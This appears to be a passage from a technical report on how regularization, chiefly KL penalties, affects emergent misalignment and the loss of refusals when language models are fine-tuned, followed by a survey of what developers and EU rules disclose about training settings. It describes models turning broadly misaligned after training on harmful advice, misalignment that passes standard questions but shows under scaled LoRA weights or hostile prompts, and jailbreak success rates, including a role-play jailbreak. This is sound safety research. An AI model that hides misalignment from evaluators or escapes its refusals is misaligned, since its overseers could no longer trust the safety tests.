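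The tests can also miss misalignment that appears only in situations the developer did not think to include. Signals from inside the model are not yet a dependable substitute for these tests. Rao and colleagues looked for sudden changes of direction in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw one in the first round of risky training but not in later rounds. Li, Dai and colleagues tried to reduce a model's misalignment by removing a pattern of internal activity associated with it. This worked when the pattern came from the same model, but removing a pattern taken from a copy trained on insecure code made the misalignment worse.

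A trial run on a small model may also give false reassurance. In the code experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters became misaligned with both random seeds, so a developer needs to test the model that customers will use.

Customers cannot follow the procedure if a fine-tuning service returns only the final model. They can train several copies with different learning rates or numbers of epochs and compare them, but each copy requires a full training run. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried splitting the data into parts and fine-tuning GPT-4o on one part after another. Training on small parts produced no measurable change, while training on large ones went past the point where misalignment began.

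## Penalising divergence from the safe model in supervised fine-tuning

A developer can also add a KL penalty to SFT, with the safe model as the reference. In several experiments, this penalty prevented most of the emergent misalignment that harmful training data would otherwise have caused. Its drawbacks depend on the text used to measure the divergence. Measuring it on the new task's examples also makes the task harder to learn, and in one experiment it stopped a model from learning some tasks at all. A penalty measured on other text interferes less with the task but mainly protects behaviour that resembles that text. When researchers removed this second kind of penalty and kept training on harmful data, broad misalignment returned.

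### The loss and what it takes to compute

The training software minimizes

loss = cross-entropy on the training answers + λ × KL divergence from the safe model

Cross-entropy is the ordinary SFT loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each correct next token. λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in reinforcement learning. Because the answers in SFT are fixed, the software can calculate the divergence from the two models' probabilities for every possible next token instead of estimating it from samples.

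The software also has to run the safe model on the same text. With full fine-tuning, that means keeping a second copy of the model in memory, which takes about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. LoRA avoids the second copy because the original weights stay frozen. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that switching off the LoRA correction for one extra pass gives the safe model's probabilities. If the safety training is itself a separate LoRA correction rather than part of the frozen weights, the developer has to leave that one on.

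The penalty still takes extra memory. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) note in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that the software must hold both models' scores for the whole vocabulary at each token. For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is 75 million numbers per model.

### Measuring divergence on the new task or on other text

On the new task's own examples, the two parts of the loss pull in different directions. If the software computes the KL divergence with the safe model first, the loss is lowest when

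probability of a token = (its share in the training answers + λ × its probability under the safe model) / (1 + λ)

So the best solution is a weighted average of the training data and the safe model. Suppose the training answers always use a token to which the safe model gives a probability of 1%:

| λ | Probability of the new token in the best solution |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 51% |
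| 10 | 10% |

The penalty resists any change from the safe model's answers, whether the change is a customer's new task or a loss of safety.

If the penalty is applied to text outside the fine-tuning data, the loss on that text has no cross-entropy term, so the best solution there is to match the safe model at any value of λ. This goal conflicts with learning the fine-tuning data only because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. But the developer has to choose the other text and may leave out the situations where behaviour goes wrong. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a narrower penalty, applied to safety-related tokens.

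Training on the safe model's own answers has almost the same effect as a KL penalty on other text, because the average cross-entropy on answers sampled from the safe model equals the KL divergence plus a constant. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) had four models write safety-related requests and answer them, then mixed these examples into later fine-tuning as 10% of the data, which corresponds to a λ of 0.11 in the loss formula. Across five harmless fine-tuning tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.58% of test prompts, compared with 6.28% without the added examples. Most task scores changed by less than a point, although Mistral-7B lost nine points on one task. Unlike a KL penalty alone, *GR-SAP* also replaced the models' unsafe answers with safer ones and gave those examples extra weight.

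Adding safe answers from another source to the training data can work much less well than penalising divergence from the safe model. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to preserve its other behaviour using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adding these examples to the training data made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave one of the two best trade-offs between alignment and learning the task among the seven methods tried. This may be because a written answer gives the model only one token to copy at each position, which it can memorise, while the safe model's probabilities also cover all the alternatives.

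The protection depends on how similar the other text is to the behaviour at risk. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became more likely to agree with wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. On greatest-common-divisor problems, only examples of correcting users on that same type of problem prevented this. Results varied widely across the six seeds.

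Penalising divergence on the new task's examples may still protect behaviour elsewhere if, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, divergence on those examples predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues reported a weaker link, but they estimated divergence from only 100 examples.

### Five defences against emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues compared five methods that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

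- A KL penalty measured on the fine-tuning data, with λ at 0.1.
- LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the model's internal activity.
- Persona vectors, which add a pattern of activity associated with evil answers during training. The weights then have less need to move in that direction to fit the data, and the software removes the pattern afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil in the system prompt during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards.
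- Interleaving, which mixes in harmless examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and one epoch. They then asked the eight standard questions about general conduct in three formats each, along with new questions from the same field as the training data. A high rate of bad answers in that field shows that the model learned what the data taught. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, since a defence should not block the customer's task. Averaged over the four datasets, the results were:

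| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training field | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
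| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment and almost all the incoherence, but the model learned only about half as much of the task. Interleaving with selected examples did best overall. LDIFS made no difference at any of the five strengths tested, so those strengths may all have been too low.

To select examples for interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues gave each candidate this score:

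score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the safe model) / (loss of the safe model + a small constant)

High scores go to answers that a safe model would give and a misaligned one would not. For example, an answer with a loss of 0.8 under the safe model and 1.2 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. Many high-scoring answers were refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The misaligned models used for scoring were trained on different datasets from the one being tested, so the method does not require knowing in advance what a customer will train on.

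The ranking was less clear with the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. General misalignment averaged 30.3% without a defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% when selected examples made up 5% of the data. Raising their share to 20% cut the rate to 0.8%. The KL penalty again reduced task learning by more than half. All of these scores come from single runs.

Kaczér and colleagues also tried weaker and stronger penalties on the 7-billion-parameter model, which allows a rough matched comparison. The table compares each run with the undefended model:

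| Training data | Task learned at λ = 0.03 | Fall in general misalignment at λ = 0.03 | Task learned at λ = 0.1 | Fall in general misalignment at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97% | 87% | 50% | 91% |
| Legal advice | 86% | 27% | 40% | 88% |
| Medical advice | 102% | 48% | 69% | 92% |
| Security advice | 90% | 47% | 39% | 92% |

With the weaker penalty, the model trained on code learned nearly the whole task and lost most of its general misalignment. On the three advice datasets, a penalty weak enough to allow most of the learning left at least half of the misalignment. Much of the apparent benefit at λ = 0.1 therefore came from the model learning less of the task. The general questions resemble advice more than code, as Li, Dai and colleagues noted, so the penalty may be less able to separate them from the advice task.

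### Tasks that contradict what the model knows

A defence also has to let customers teach the model harmless things. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. None of the other methods prevented the model from learning these tasks.

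The weighted-average formula does not explain such a complete failure. At λ = 0.1, it predicts that a fully trained model would still give the new answer about 91% of the time. One epoch may have been too short to train the model fully. Or the software may have summed the divergence over all the tokens in an answer but averaged the cross-entropy, which would make the penalty much stronger than its λ suggests.

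The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The model scored 0% before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% with the KL penalty. A model with little ability in Faroese may make few confident predictions for the penalty to preserve, whereas it predicts with near certainty that 4 + 2 equals 6. The penalty may cause the most trouble for customers whose data contradict the model's confident predictions, such as an in-house code that gives ordinary words new meanings.

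### Six objectives and a puzzling result

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data with six training objectives, using LoRA and budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. The objectives were SFT, DPO, inoculation prompting, a KL penalty, conditional fine-tuning and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Conditional fine-tuning puts a safe or unsafe label before each prompt. ORPO adds a term to the SFT loss that favours a safe answer over an unsafe one.

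They then used five kinds of jailbreak on harmful requests from StrongREJECT. These are the average ASRs across all attacks and training budgets:

| Objective | School maths (GSM8K) | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
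| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of training objective has little effect on safety in small runs but a large effect in large ones. They report that SFT and DPO make models much easier to attack as training continues, while ORPO and the KL penalty substantially limit the damage. Yet on school maths, the KL penalty has the highest average attack success rate of all six objectives, and SFT has the second lowest.

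The gap may arise partly because the main graph for school maths covers one jailbreak, which asks the model to play a character with no restrictions, while the table averages over all five. Averaging over training budgets cannot easily explain it, because if all the objectives start at a similar ASR and the KL model's rises more slowly, its average should be lower than SFT's. The KL model must therefore have done worse on some of the other jailbreaks, and the benefit the paper describes may apply only to certain attacks.

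The penalty was also very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, a hundredth of the main value that Kaczér and colleagues used. Even a λ of 0.01 barely reduced the misalignment caused by legal advice in their experiments, from 25.3% to 23.5%. At 0.001, training with the penalty may be almost the same as ordinary SFT, and the difference between the two in the table could be partly chance. The 95% intervals do not overlap (±1.2 points for SFT and ±1.6 for the KL penalty), but if they leave out the variation between training runs, a three-point gap would not be surprising. On the other three datasets, the two objectives differ by less than a point.

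The printed formula may also have a sign error, since it subtracts the KL term from the task loss, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference. This is probably a misprint. If the software has the same error, that could help explain the high ASR on school maths, but it would not fit the results of a second test.

That test used questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. After 400,000 tokens or more of school maths, models trained with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more often with statements expressing these traits. Models trained with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. Such a clear effect is surprising for a coefficient of 0.001, unless the software scaled the penalty up. Until someone repeats the experiment with several coefficients, this result is weak evidence both for and against the KL penalty.

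The comparison with ORPO is not entirely fair either, because ORPO and DPO were trained on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, which the KL penalty and SFT did not have. ORPO also learned less of the task than inoculation prompting. At 800,000 tokens of school maths, ORPO reached 60.0% accuracy with an ASR of 8.7%, while inoculation prompting reached 73.5% with an ASR of 9.3%.

### Teaching a model only bad medical advice

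In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, models trained on bad advice tended to become broadly misaligned unless the penalty also hindered them in learning the task. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. They tried to train a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, then compared it with a broadly misaligned one.

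Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not teach the model to give bad advice only on medical questions. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Removing the general misalignment completely took about 12 good examples for each bad one, but at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

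A KL penalty on examples from other fields did work. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a similar one in another field, such as finance. They trained the model on the bad medical advice while penalizing divergence from the original chat model on the rewritten examples, which included both good and bad answers. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Unlike Kaczér and colleagues' penalty, this one did not apply to the task itself.

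Soligo and colleagues trained three pairs of narrowly and broadly misaligned models, one with rank-1 LoRA, one with rank-32 LoRA, and one with a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The best penalty coefficient, λ, for the steering vector was 1,000,000, ten million times the value that Kaczér and colleagues used for LoRA. A value of λ that works in one set-up therefore doesn't indicate the right value for another.

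They compared each pair in two ways:

1. **Efficiency.** They scaled the trained change up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a smaller change to the model. This held even when each solution was at its best size.
2. **Stability.** They replaced part of the trained change with random noise and measured how quickly the loss rose. If x is the original change and y is noise at right angles to it, the new change is √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y. At ε = 0.6, for example, 80% of x remains. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution in all three set-ups.

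A broadly misaligned model fits medical data better than one trained to be bad only at medicine. This may be because the narrow model has to recognize medical questions, and failing to do so raises its loss sharply. Suppose it gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9 on 95% of the examples, but only 0.01 on the 5% that it fails to recognize as medical. Its average loss is 0.33. A broadly misaligned model that always gives the harmful token a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22, even though its average probability is lower. This is a hypothesis, and one reason to doubt it is that a capable model should rarely fail to recognize a medical question.

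### Misalignment that a weak penalty hides

Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but had still learned the broad solution. Their misalignment appeared when Soligo and colleagues scaled up the change made by fine-tuning. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned under the same scaling.

A low misalignment rate under a KL penalty can therefore mean either that the model never learned the bad behaviour or that it learned it too weakly to show. Other models also passed the standard questions but failed under a hostile prompt or an unusual format. With LoRA, a developer can run the scaling test without new training by multiplying the correction by, say, 1.5 or 2 and repeating the safety tests. Very large factors may damage the model in other ways, so the developer should also check that its answers stay coherent.

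### When the penalty ends

Soligo and colleagues also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the bad medical advice. Both the steering vector and the LoRA models became broadly misaligned, because the penalty had kept them at a solution that training on the data alone did not favour. Conversely, adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made its misalignment narrow.

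This suggests that a KL penalty can protect a behaviour during one round of training without making it more durable in the next. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can apply the penalty to every job, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

Yanagisawa and colleagues reached a more hopeful result with a different kind of behaviour. They studied traits that a model picks up by accident when it learns from another model's answers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for three epochs on maths solutions that another model had written in French, then asked it questions in English. Before training, a language detector classified 5.5% of its answers as French, mostly by mistake, and it solved 29.3% of the maths problems. They tried the KL penalty at different times, measuring it on the fine-tuning data with a top strength of 1:

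| When the penalty applied | French answers, average over the run | Maths accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First epoch, then fading to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

Applying the penalty only in the first epoch prevented nearly all of the unwanted French and kept most of the improvement in maths. The French figures are averages over the whole run, including the epoch with the penalty. If the rate stayed at 5.5% in that epoch, it averaged about 8% over the next two. Without any penalty, the rate passed 90% within 100 steps. The model with the early penalty trained for about 128 steps after the penalty ended, so the penalty seems to have done more than delay the change. The average for the last row includes two epochs with no penalty, so it is a poor measure of how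 well a late penalty works.

The same pattern appeared with a preference for particular animals. Across five models trained on maths solutions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points, and the fading penalty cut the rise to 0.9 points. Maths accuracy rose almost as much with the penalty (22.2 points) as without it (23.0 points).

The two studies conflict on whether a penalty has a lasting effect, and neither explains the difference. The run after the penalty ended may have been too short for the French to return. An early penalty may also lead a model to a different solution that later training does little to change. The result from Soligo and colleagues is more relevant to safety, because Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to study misalignment as well but could not reliably produce it in their models.

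### Whether good behaviour would fade in the same way

Soligo and colleagues trained on harmful answers, which a broadly harmful model fits well. Becoming harmful would not help a model fit ordinary customer data in this way. A safe model that refuses only harmful requests already fits these data, so removing a KL penalty might change little.

However, the same reasoning can count against refusals. Most customer data contain no requests that a model should refuse, so a model that answers everything fits the data as well as one that first checks whether a request is harmful, and it may be the simpler solution. Refusing only harmful requests would then be like giving bad advice only on medical questions, a conditional behaviour that training tends to replace with an unconditional one. The loss of refusals that Guo and colleagues saw after harmless fine-tuning is consistent with this, though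 they explain it differently.

A more optimistic possibility is that broad good behaviour is itself an efficient and stable solution, so a model might return to it after a little good training. Rao and colleagues saw smaller gradients when they trained a misaligned model on safe financial advice than on risky advice, and suggest that a model needs weaker updates to become safe again. But the safe answers in their original data were much longer, which could also make the gradients smaller.

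It is also uncertain whether a model has one broad solution to return to. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets arrive at the same internal representation of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues found this only for similar kinds of data. They measured the similarity between the directions in the model's internal activity that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Soligo and colleagues' findings on medical advice may therefore not hold for other data, let alone for good behaviour.

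None of these studies directly tested whether the penalty's effect lasts after the penalty is removed. Such a test would fine-tune a safe model on harmless data with a KL penalty measured on harmful requests, then remove the penalty, continue training on harmless data and track the attack success rate (ASR). It would compare this model, at equal task performance, with a second model trained the same way but without the penalty at any stage.

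## What developers document about regularization

Developers publish some regularization settings and leave out others, even when they release a model's weights. The training descriptions for Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 give no weight decay rates, and DeepSeek gives the formula for its KL penalty but not the penalty's strength. The unreported settings are often software defaults, so a model can be trained with a setting that nobody chose. The best-known index of AI transparency has no indicator for these settings, and the EU's documentation rules mainly serve regulators.

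### What two recent reports include

Olmo 3 is one of the most open model families, since the Allen Institute for AI released its data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3.2 with a technical report. The table shows what the developers give in their training descriptions and tables of settings:

| Model and stage | Weight decay | KL strength and reference model | Length of training | How the developers chose a checkpoint |
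|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | Embeddings exempt, no rate | Does not apply | 5.93 trillion tokens (7B), 5.5 trillion (32B) | End of the run |
| Olmo 3, SFT | No rate | Does not apply | Two epochs | Test scores and informal questions, then a merge |
| Olmo 3, DPO | No rate | β = 5, the model at the start of DPO | One epoch | Test scores and informal questions |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | No rate | No penalty | 450 to 1,400 steps at first release | No rule in the table of settings |
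| DeepSeek-V3.2, continued pretraining | No rate | Does not apply | 1,000 steps, then 15,000 | No rule |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reinforcement learning | No rate | Penalty used, but no strength or named reference | "Thousands of steps" | No rule |

None of these descriptions gives a dropout rate. The developers may not have used dropout, or they may have used it without reporting the rate.

Developers give the most detail about when to stop training. According to *Olmo 3*, the developers limited SFT to two epochs to avoid overfitting and tried several learning rates. They compared the resulting checkpoints on benchmarks and then on what they call "vibe-test" questions. The final thinking model is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. In DPO, they used dataset size to control when training stopped, because performance rose with more training up to a point and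 then fell. They chose 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, depending on the model.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, notes that most papers in the field do not specify how they selected a checkpoint. In its own results, using the best checkpoint of each run instead of the one at a fixed training budget added 1.98 points to the scores of the baseline methods and 1.71 to those of the new method, and reversed some differences of less than a point. A checkpoint chosen for its peak maths score could also come from an earlier or later stage in the decline of refusals, so safety comparisons also need to report how checkpoints were selected.

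### Which missing numbers matter

Some omissions make little difference. In the longer stage of DeepSeek's continued pretraining, the learning rate was 0.0000073 for 15,000 steps. Even with a weight decay of 0.1, a weight with no gradient would have lost only about 1% of its size.

The missing KL strength is a more serious omission. In the earlier worked example, lowering the KL strength, β, from 1 to 0.1 raised compliance with a harmful request from 2.7% to 99.6%, so a reader who knows only that DeepSeek used a KL penalty cannot tell how much that penalty restrained the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also does not list the strengths that suited different subjects.

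Weight decay can also matter in SFT if the run is long enough. Olmo 3's 7B thinking model trained on 45.4 billion tokens in batches of about 1 million, which is roughly 45,000 steps if the total includes both epochs. At the stated learning rate of 0.00005, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight that received no gradient by up to 20%, and by less if the learning rate fell during the run.

A stated number can mislead too. Olmo 3's DPO strength of 5 looks 50 times as strict as the common default of 0.1. However, the developers used a version of DPO that divides β by the length of each answer in tokens. If both answers in a pair have the same length, the equivalent β in ordinary DPO is:

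equivalent β = 5 / number of tokens

Olmo 3's effective β is 0.1 for 50-token answers, the same as the default, but 0.01 for 500-token answers and 0.001 for a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. On long answers, it therefore holds the model less tightly to its reference than the default would.

### Whether developers used to disclose more

Three influential reports gave the strength of the KL penalty. OpenAI used 0.02 in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic used 0.001 in its 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, and said that such a weak penalty might be unnecessary. Meta used 0.01 for the two smaller Llama 2 chat models in 2023 and 0.005 for the larger ones.

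OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models for 16 epochs with a dropout rate of 0.2 and chose the final one by its reward-model score. Meta used a weight decay of 0.1 in pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. It ran SFT for two epochs and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's account of its reinforcement learning contains fewer of these numbers than Meta's. Olmo 3's developers disclosed more, releasing the data and code as well as a report, which none of the three earlier developers did in full. These reports are too few to establish a trend across the industry, but they show that large companies once published these settings for their main chat models.

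### Details that one number leaves out

Developers often exempt some weights from weight decay, so a stated rate can be an incomplete description. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, examined OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Its configuration sets weight decay to 0.1 but exempts the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. It applies the decay to the normalization gains, learned multipliers that scale the output of each attention and feed-forward block. OLMo 2's developers said they exempted the embeddings to keep training stable, but did not discuss decaying the gains.

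The two choices push the weights in opposite directions. If a decayed weight receives mostly random updates, its typical size settles near

√(learning rate / (2 × weight decay))

which is about 0.045 at OLMo 2 1B's peak learning rate of 0.0004. An exempt weight has no such limit. In the 1B model, the typical size of the embeddings grew from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 after 300,000 steps. Meanwhile, the gain of the first attention block fell from 0.58 at 10,000 steps to about 0.055 by 150,000. By step 100,000, the raw embeddings supplied 92% of the signal entering the second layer, up from almost none at step 10,000.

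This affects a common test of plasticity, in which researchers replace a model's embeddings and measure how quickly it learns new ones. Later checkpoints of OLMo 2 do worse on the test, and Nakatsuka and Kubo found two causes other than a loss of the ability to learn. A fixed learning rate makes relatively smaller changes to an embedding table with larger values, and the rest of the model has adapted to the statistics of the old embeddings. When they scaled the learning rate to the size of the table's values and built the new embeddings by shuffling the old ones, later checkpoints relearned faster than an early one.

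They then pretrained small networks with all four combinations of the two choices, using three seeds for each:

| What the decay applied to, besides the main weight matrices | Extra relearning loss from a fixed learning rate | Share of the second layer's input from raw embeddings | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.137 | 5% | 4.354 |
| Gains only, as in OLMo 2 | 0.228 | 77% | 4.302 |
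| Embeddings only | 0.007 | 1% | 4.393 |
| Both | 0.017 | 32% | 4.359 |

OLMo 2's combination had the lowest pretraining loss, so it may well be a good choice. But someone who knew only that the weight decay was 0.1 could mistake the combination's side effect for a loss of plasticity. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested how models relearn a vocabulary and did not measure refusals.

The exemption also complicates experiments that vary the decay rate. Under OLMo 2's configuration, raising the rate from 0.1 to 1.0 would lower the level at which the gains settle by a factor of about 3.2 but leave the embeddings exempt, so the experiment would change the balance between the gains and the embeddings as well as the strength of the decay. Papers can report such exemptions briefly. *Masked Language Flow Models* (2026) does so in two sentences, stating that weight decay applies only to trainable matrices, not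 to bias terms or other one-dimensional parameters.

Configuration files are not always reliable records either. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran part of OLMo 2 1B's official training and listed the settings by stage. The configured weight for the z-loss, a penalty that discourages very large output scores, was 0.00001, but the weight in effect was 0.0001. Someone who copied the configured value into different software could train with a tenth of the penalty weight the original developers used.

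### Software defaults

When a developer does not set a value, the training software supplies one. These were the defaults in widely used open-source libraries in 2025:

| Software | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's AdamW optimizer | Weight decay | 0.01 |
| Hugging Face's Trainer | Weight decay | 0 |
| Hugging Face's PEFT library | LoRA dropout | 0 |
| Hugging Face's TRL library, DPO | β | 0.1 |
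| Hugging Face's TRL library, GRPO | β | 0 (0.04 in early versions) |

Hugging Face's Trainer normally uses PyTorch's optimizer but passes its own weight decay value to it, so the two defaults differ. The difference is negligible in a short fine-tuning run. In a pretraining run of 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, a decay of 0.01 would shrink a weight that received no gradient to 74% of its original value, compared with 5% at the usual 0.1.

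For GRPO, the default in TRL determines whether there is a KL penalty at all, and it differs between versions. Two researchers could therefore both report "default settings" when only one of them trained with a penalty. The library's maintainers chose the default, usually for general convenience and without the user's safety training in mind. Researchers tend to report the settings they tuned, so they can easily leave out one they never changed.

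OLMo 2 1B's weight decay in reinforcement learning may be a software default. Banaei and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.1 in mid-training (a late stage of pretraining), zero in SFT and DPO, and 0.01 in reinforcement learning. The last value matches PyTorch's default, and there is no obvious reason to turn weight decay off for two stages and then turn it on again at a tenth of its earlier strength.

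Researchers also reuse settings from earlier papers. Han and colleagues call 0.1 the "standard default value" for pretraining weight decay. They took their main fine-tuning settings from an earlier paper, and their table of those settings has no row for weight decay. The omission is probably harmless in such short runs, but it shows that a setting can go unreported even in a study of that setting.

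### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For closed models, most of the public evidence about disclosure comes from broader surveys. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 pass-or-fail indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

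The fall in scores is an inexact measure of declining openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that the researchers revised the indicators in 2025 for the first time. They also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did stop disclosing information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

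None of the 100 indicators names weight decay, dropout, KL penalties or hyperparameters in general. Three of them cover training methods:

- **Model stages:** whether the company discloses every stage of development.
- **Model objectives:** whether it clearly describes what each stage trains the model to do.
- **Code access:** whether it releases code that lets other people train and run the model.

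A company could apparently satisfy the indicator for objectives by stating that it used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without giving the penalty's strength or the reference model. Access to the code could reveal more, but only if the code included the settings of the actual run. A company's score, high or low, therefore does not show whether it documents its regularization.

Developers that release a model's weights don't always disclose how they trained it. Wan and colleagues found that two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, scored an average of 81 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Customers can fine-tune models from all five companies, but they know much less about how the last three trained theirs.

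### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must cover training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the developer designed the model to optimize for, and the relevance of different parameters. The annex does not name weight decay, dropout or KL penalties, though a KL penalty could well count as a key design choice.

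The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a standard way to record this information. The form calls for a general description of the main training stages and the reasons for key decisions, so a company could probably complete it without listing the settings for each stage.

Developers must give the Annex XI documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. Companies that build products on a model receive different information under Annex XII, which includes the model's architecture, inputs and outputs, and acceptable uses, but not the choices made in training. A customer who plans to fine-tune a model therefore has no right under these provisions to learn which KL penalty or stopping rule shaped its refusals.

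The Act also exempts many open-source models from the Annex XI duty, unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. Signing the code of practice may not make companies much more open about training. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies.

### The case for and against disclosure

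Disclosing regularization settings would help explain why safety training lasts in one model and not in another. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, within the range tested, a weaker KL penalty during safety training led to higher safety scores after later fine-tuning. A weaker penalty lets the model move further from its reference model. The researchers considered only penalty strengths that preserved the model's helpfulness. A customer choosing between two models with equal refusal rates would therefore have reason to ask how strong a penalty each developer used.

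Full records also allow experiments that would otherwise cost too much. Banaei and colleagues started from the Allen Institute's released checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from before mid-training, with its optimizer state. They reproduced the official data order and replaced about 0.2% of the text chunks with their own documents. They used the Allen Institute's model as the control, so they had to repeat the mid-training only once.

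They then gave both models the same SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Seeing a document once had slightly raised the probability the model assigned to it, and 89% of that average increase remained after all three stages. The experiment measured memory for documents, not safe behaviour, but researchers could use the same design to test regularization by changing only the weight decay or the KL penalty in one stage of an official recipe and then measuring refusals after further training.

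Companies have commercial reasons to keep settings secret, because finding good ones costs money and a competitor could use published settings without paying for the search. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates for the SFT of its 32B thinking model, running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At the team's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the search cost about $74,000, out of an estimated $2.75 million for the whole model. A company that trains much larger models may spend far more.

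However, knowing a developer's settings helps a competitor less than the cost of finding them suggests. The best values depend on the rest of the training set-up, so a competitor with different data and a different reward model would still have to run its own search. Information about data and computing power is probably more valuable to keep secret, and Wan and colleagues found that companies are especially reluctant to disclose it.

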